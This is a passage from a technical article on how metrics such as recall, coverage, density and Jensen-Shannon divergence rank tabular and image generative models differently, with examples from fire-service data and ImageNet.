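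The third comparison is of generators for simulating a fire service's workload. *Generating Heterogeneous Multi-dimensional Data* (Corbeau, Claeys and colleagues, 2025) used 53,467 call-outs in the French department of Haute-Garonne. TVAE collapsed on these data, producing only 12 of the 58 incident types and choosing the most common one almost every time. Of the five trained models, it still had the highest precision (0.990) and density, but it had the lowest recall and coverage, and the worst Jensen-Shannon divergence on four of five variables. The divergence is computed one variable at a time, which works well here because the collapse is visible in a single variable.

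The densities in this study are on an unusual scale. Resampled real call-outs have a density near 19.5, where the formula gives about 1, so only the order of the densities is meaningful. With the published densities, TVAE ranks first of the five models on the sum of density and coverage and last on their harmonic mean. The ranking on the sum depends on the scale of density. If we divide every density by 19.5, TabDiff, a diffusion model, ranks first on the sum with 1.93, against 1.91 for TVAE.

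### Recall and coverage on ImageNet

Image generators show the conflict too. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, scored six ImageNet models in DINOv2 features. The table includes their Vendi scores, which need no real data for comparison:

| Model | Recall | Coverage | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 0.79 | 0.89 | 2,280 |
| LDM | 0.76 | 0.93 | 2,155 |
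| RQ-Transformer | 0.76 | 0.59 | 2,214 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.74 | 0.96 | 2,210 |
| GigaGAN | 0.74 | 0.70 | 2,174 |
| BigGAN | 0.44 | 0.57 | 1,655 |

ADM has the highest recall, but StyleGAN-XL has the highest coverage, at 0.96 against ADM's 0.89. These scores understate the difference between the models because coverage levels off near its maximum. With k = 5 and sets of equal size, a coverage of 0.96 corresponds to a uniform ratio of generated to real density of 0.90, and 0.89 corresponds to only 0.56. StyleGAN-XL therefore seems to put considerably more of its output where the real images are.

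RQ-Transformer, which generates an image piece by piece, ties for second on recall but is fifth on coverage. Its coverage of 0.59 corresponds to a density ratio of about 0.2. Either it makes some kinds of image far too often, or much of its output is unlike the real photographs. The second explanation is more likely because its Vendi score is the second highest, and a model that kept repeating a few kinds of image would have a low score. Precision would help decide between the two, but the paper reports only diversity scores for these models.

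Coverage is not always the better guide. Farnia and colleagues also trained StyleGAN-XL on parts of ImageNet:

| Training data | Recall | Coverage | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.96 | 2,203 |
| Half | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1,432 |
| One tenth | 0.42 | 0.93 | 255 |

The Vendi score fell by almost 90%, recall fell by over 40%, and coverage barely moved. Recall also halved, from 0.44 to 0.22, for a latent diffusion model trained on half of a face dataset, while coverage stayed at 0.74. The generated images probably lie closer together, which lowers recall but can leave coverage high, as in Park and Kim's narrow normal distribution. A developer who used coverage to decide how much training data to collect might conclude that a tenth of ImageNet is enough.

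### When the orders agree and when they part

The measures agree most easily when one generator is near the top on everything. On CUTRACT, a dataset of 10,086 prostate cancer patients with only six columns, CTGAN is first on both sums, both harmonic means and the Jensen-Shannon distance. Its leads on the sums are within the noise, but no other generator is close to it on all five measures. Similarly, among the 13 generators that Fang and colleagues compared, TabSyn is far ahead on divergence and first on the sum of precision and recall, though it is first on neither alone.

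The measures also tend to rank models in similar orders when the models differ greatly in quality. For the eight face generators that Farnia and colleagues scored, recall ranges from 0.04 to 0.44 and coverage from 0.30 to 0.74, and the two orders are nearly the same, as they are on bedrooms. On ImageNet, five of the six models have a recall between 0.74 and 0.79, so small differences in how recall and coverage work can change their order.

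Farnia and colleagues added a step, in two versions, to DiT-XL-2's sampling that pushes new images away from earlier ones. Both versions raised precision, recall, density and coverage, so both beat the original on the combined scores too. Which version ranks higher depends on the measure. One scores higher on precision and recall combined, and the other on density and coverage combined, because its density is higher (1.63 against 1.54).

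A comparison must use the same sampling settings for every model, because changing the settings can reverse the models' order even under a single score. *Random-Bridges as Stochastic Transports for Generative Models* (Goria, Mengütürk and colleagues, 2025) compared its generator with a standard diffusion model on CIFAR-10. The paper's generator had the better (lower) FID with ten sampling steps, 19.2 against 25.6, but the diffusion model had the better FID with fifty, 6.0 against 9.8.

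With settings fixed, large reversals mostly come from a few kinds of flaw, each of which lowers some scores and spares others:

| Flaw in the generated samples | Scores that stay high or good | Scores that get worse | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered around the real data | Recall | Precision, density, coverage | NFlows on PHEART |
| Accurate columns, wrong combinations | Column-by-column Jensen-Shannon distance | Precision, density, coverage | PrivBayes on PHEART |
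| Crowded into dense regions | Precision, density | Recall, coverage | TVAE on fire service data |
| Believable rows in the wrong proportions | Precision | Jensen-Shannon divergence | GReaT |
| Too little variety within each kind | Coverage | Recall | StyleGAN-XL trained on a tenth of ImageNet |
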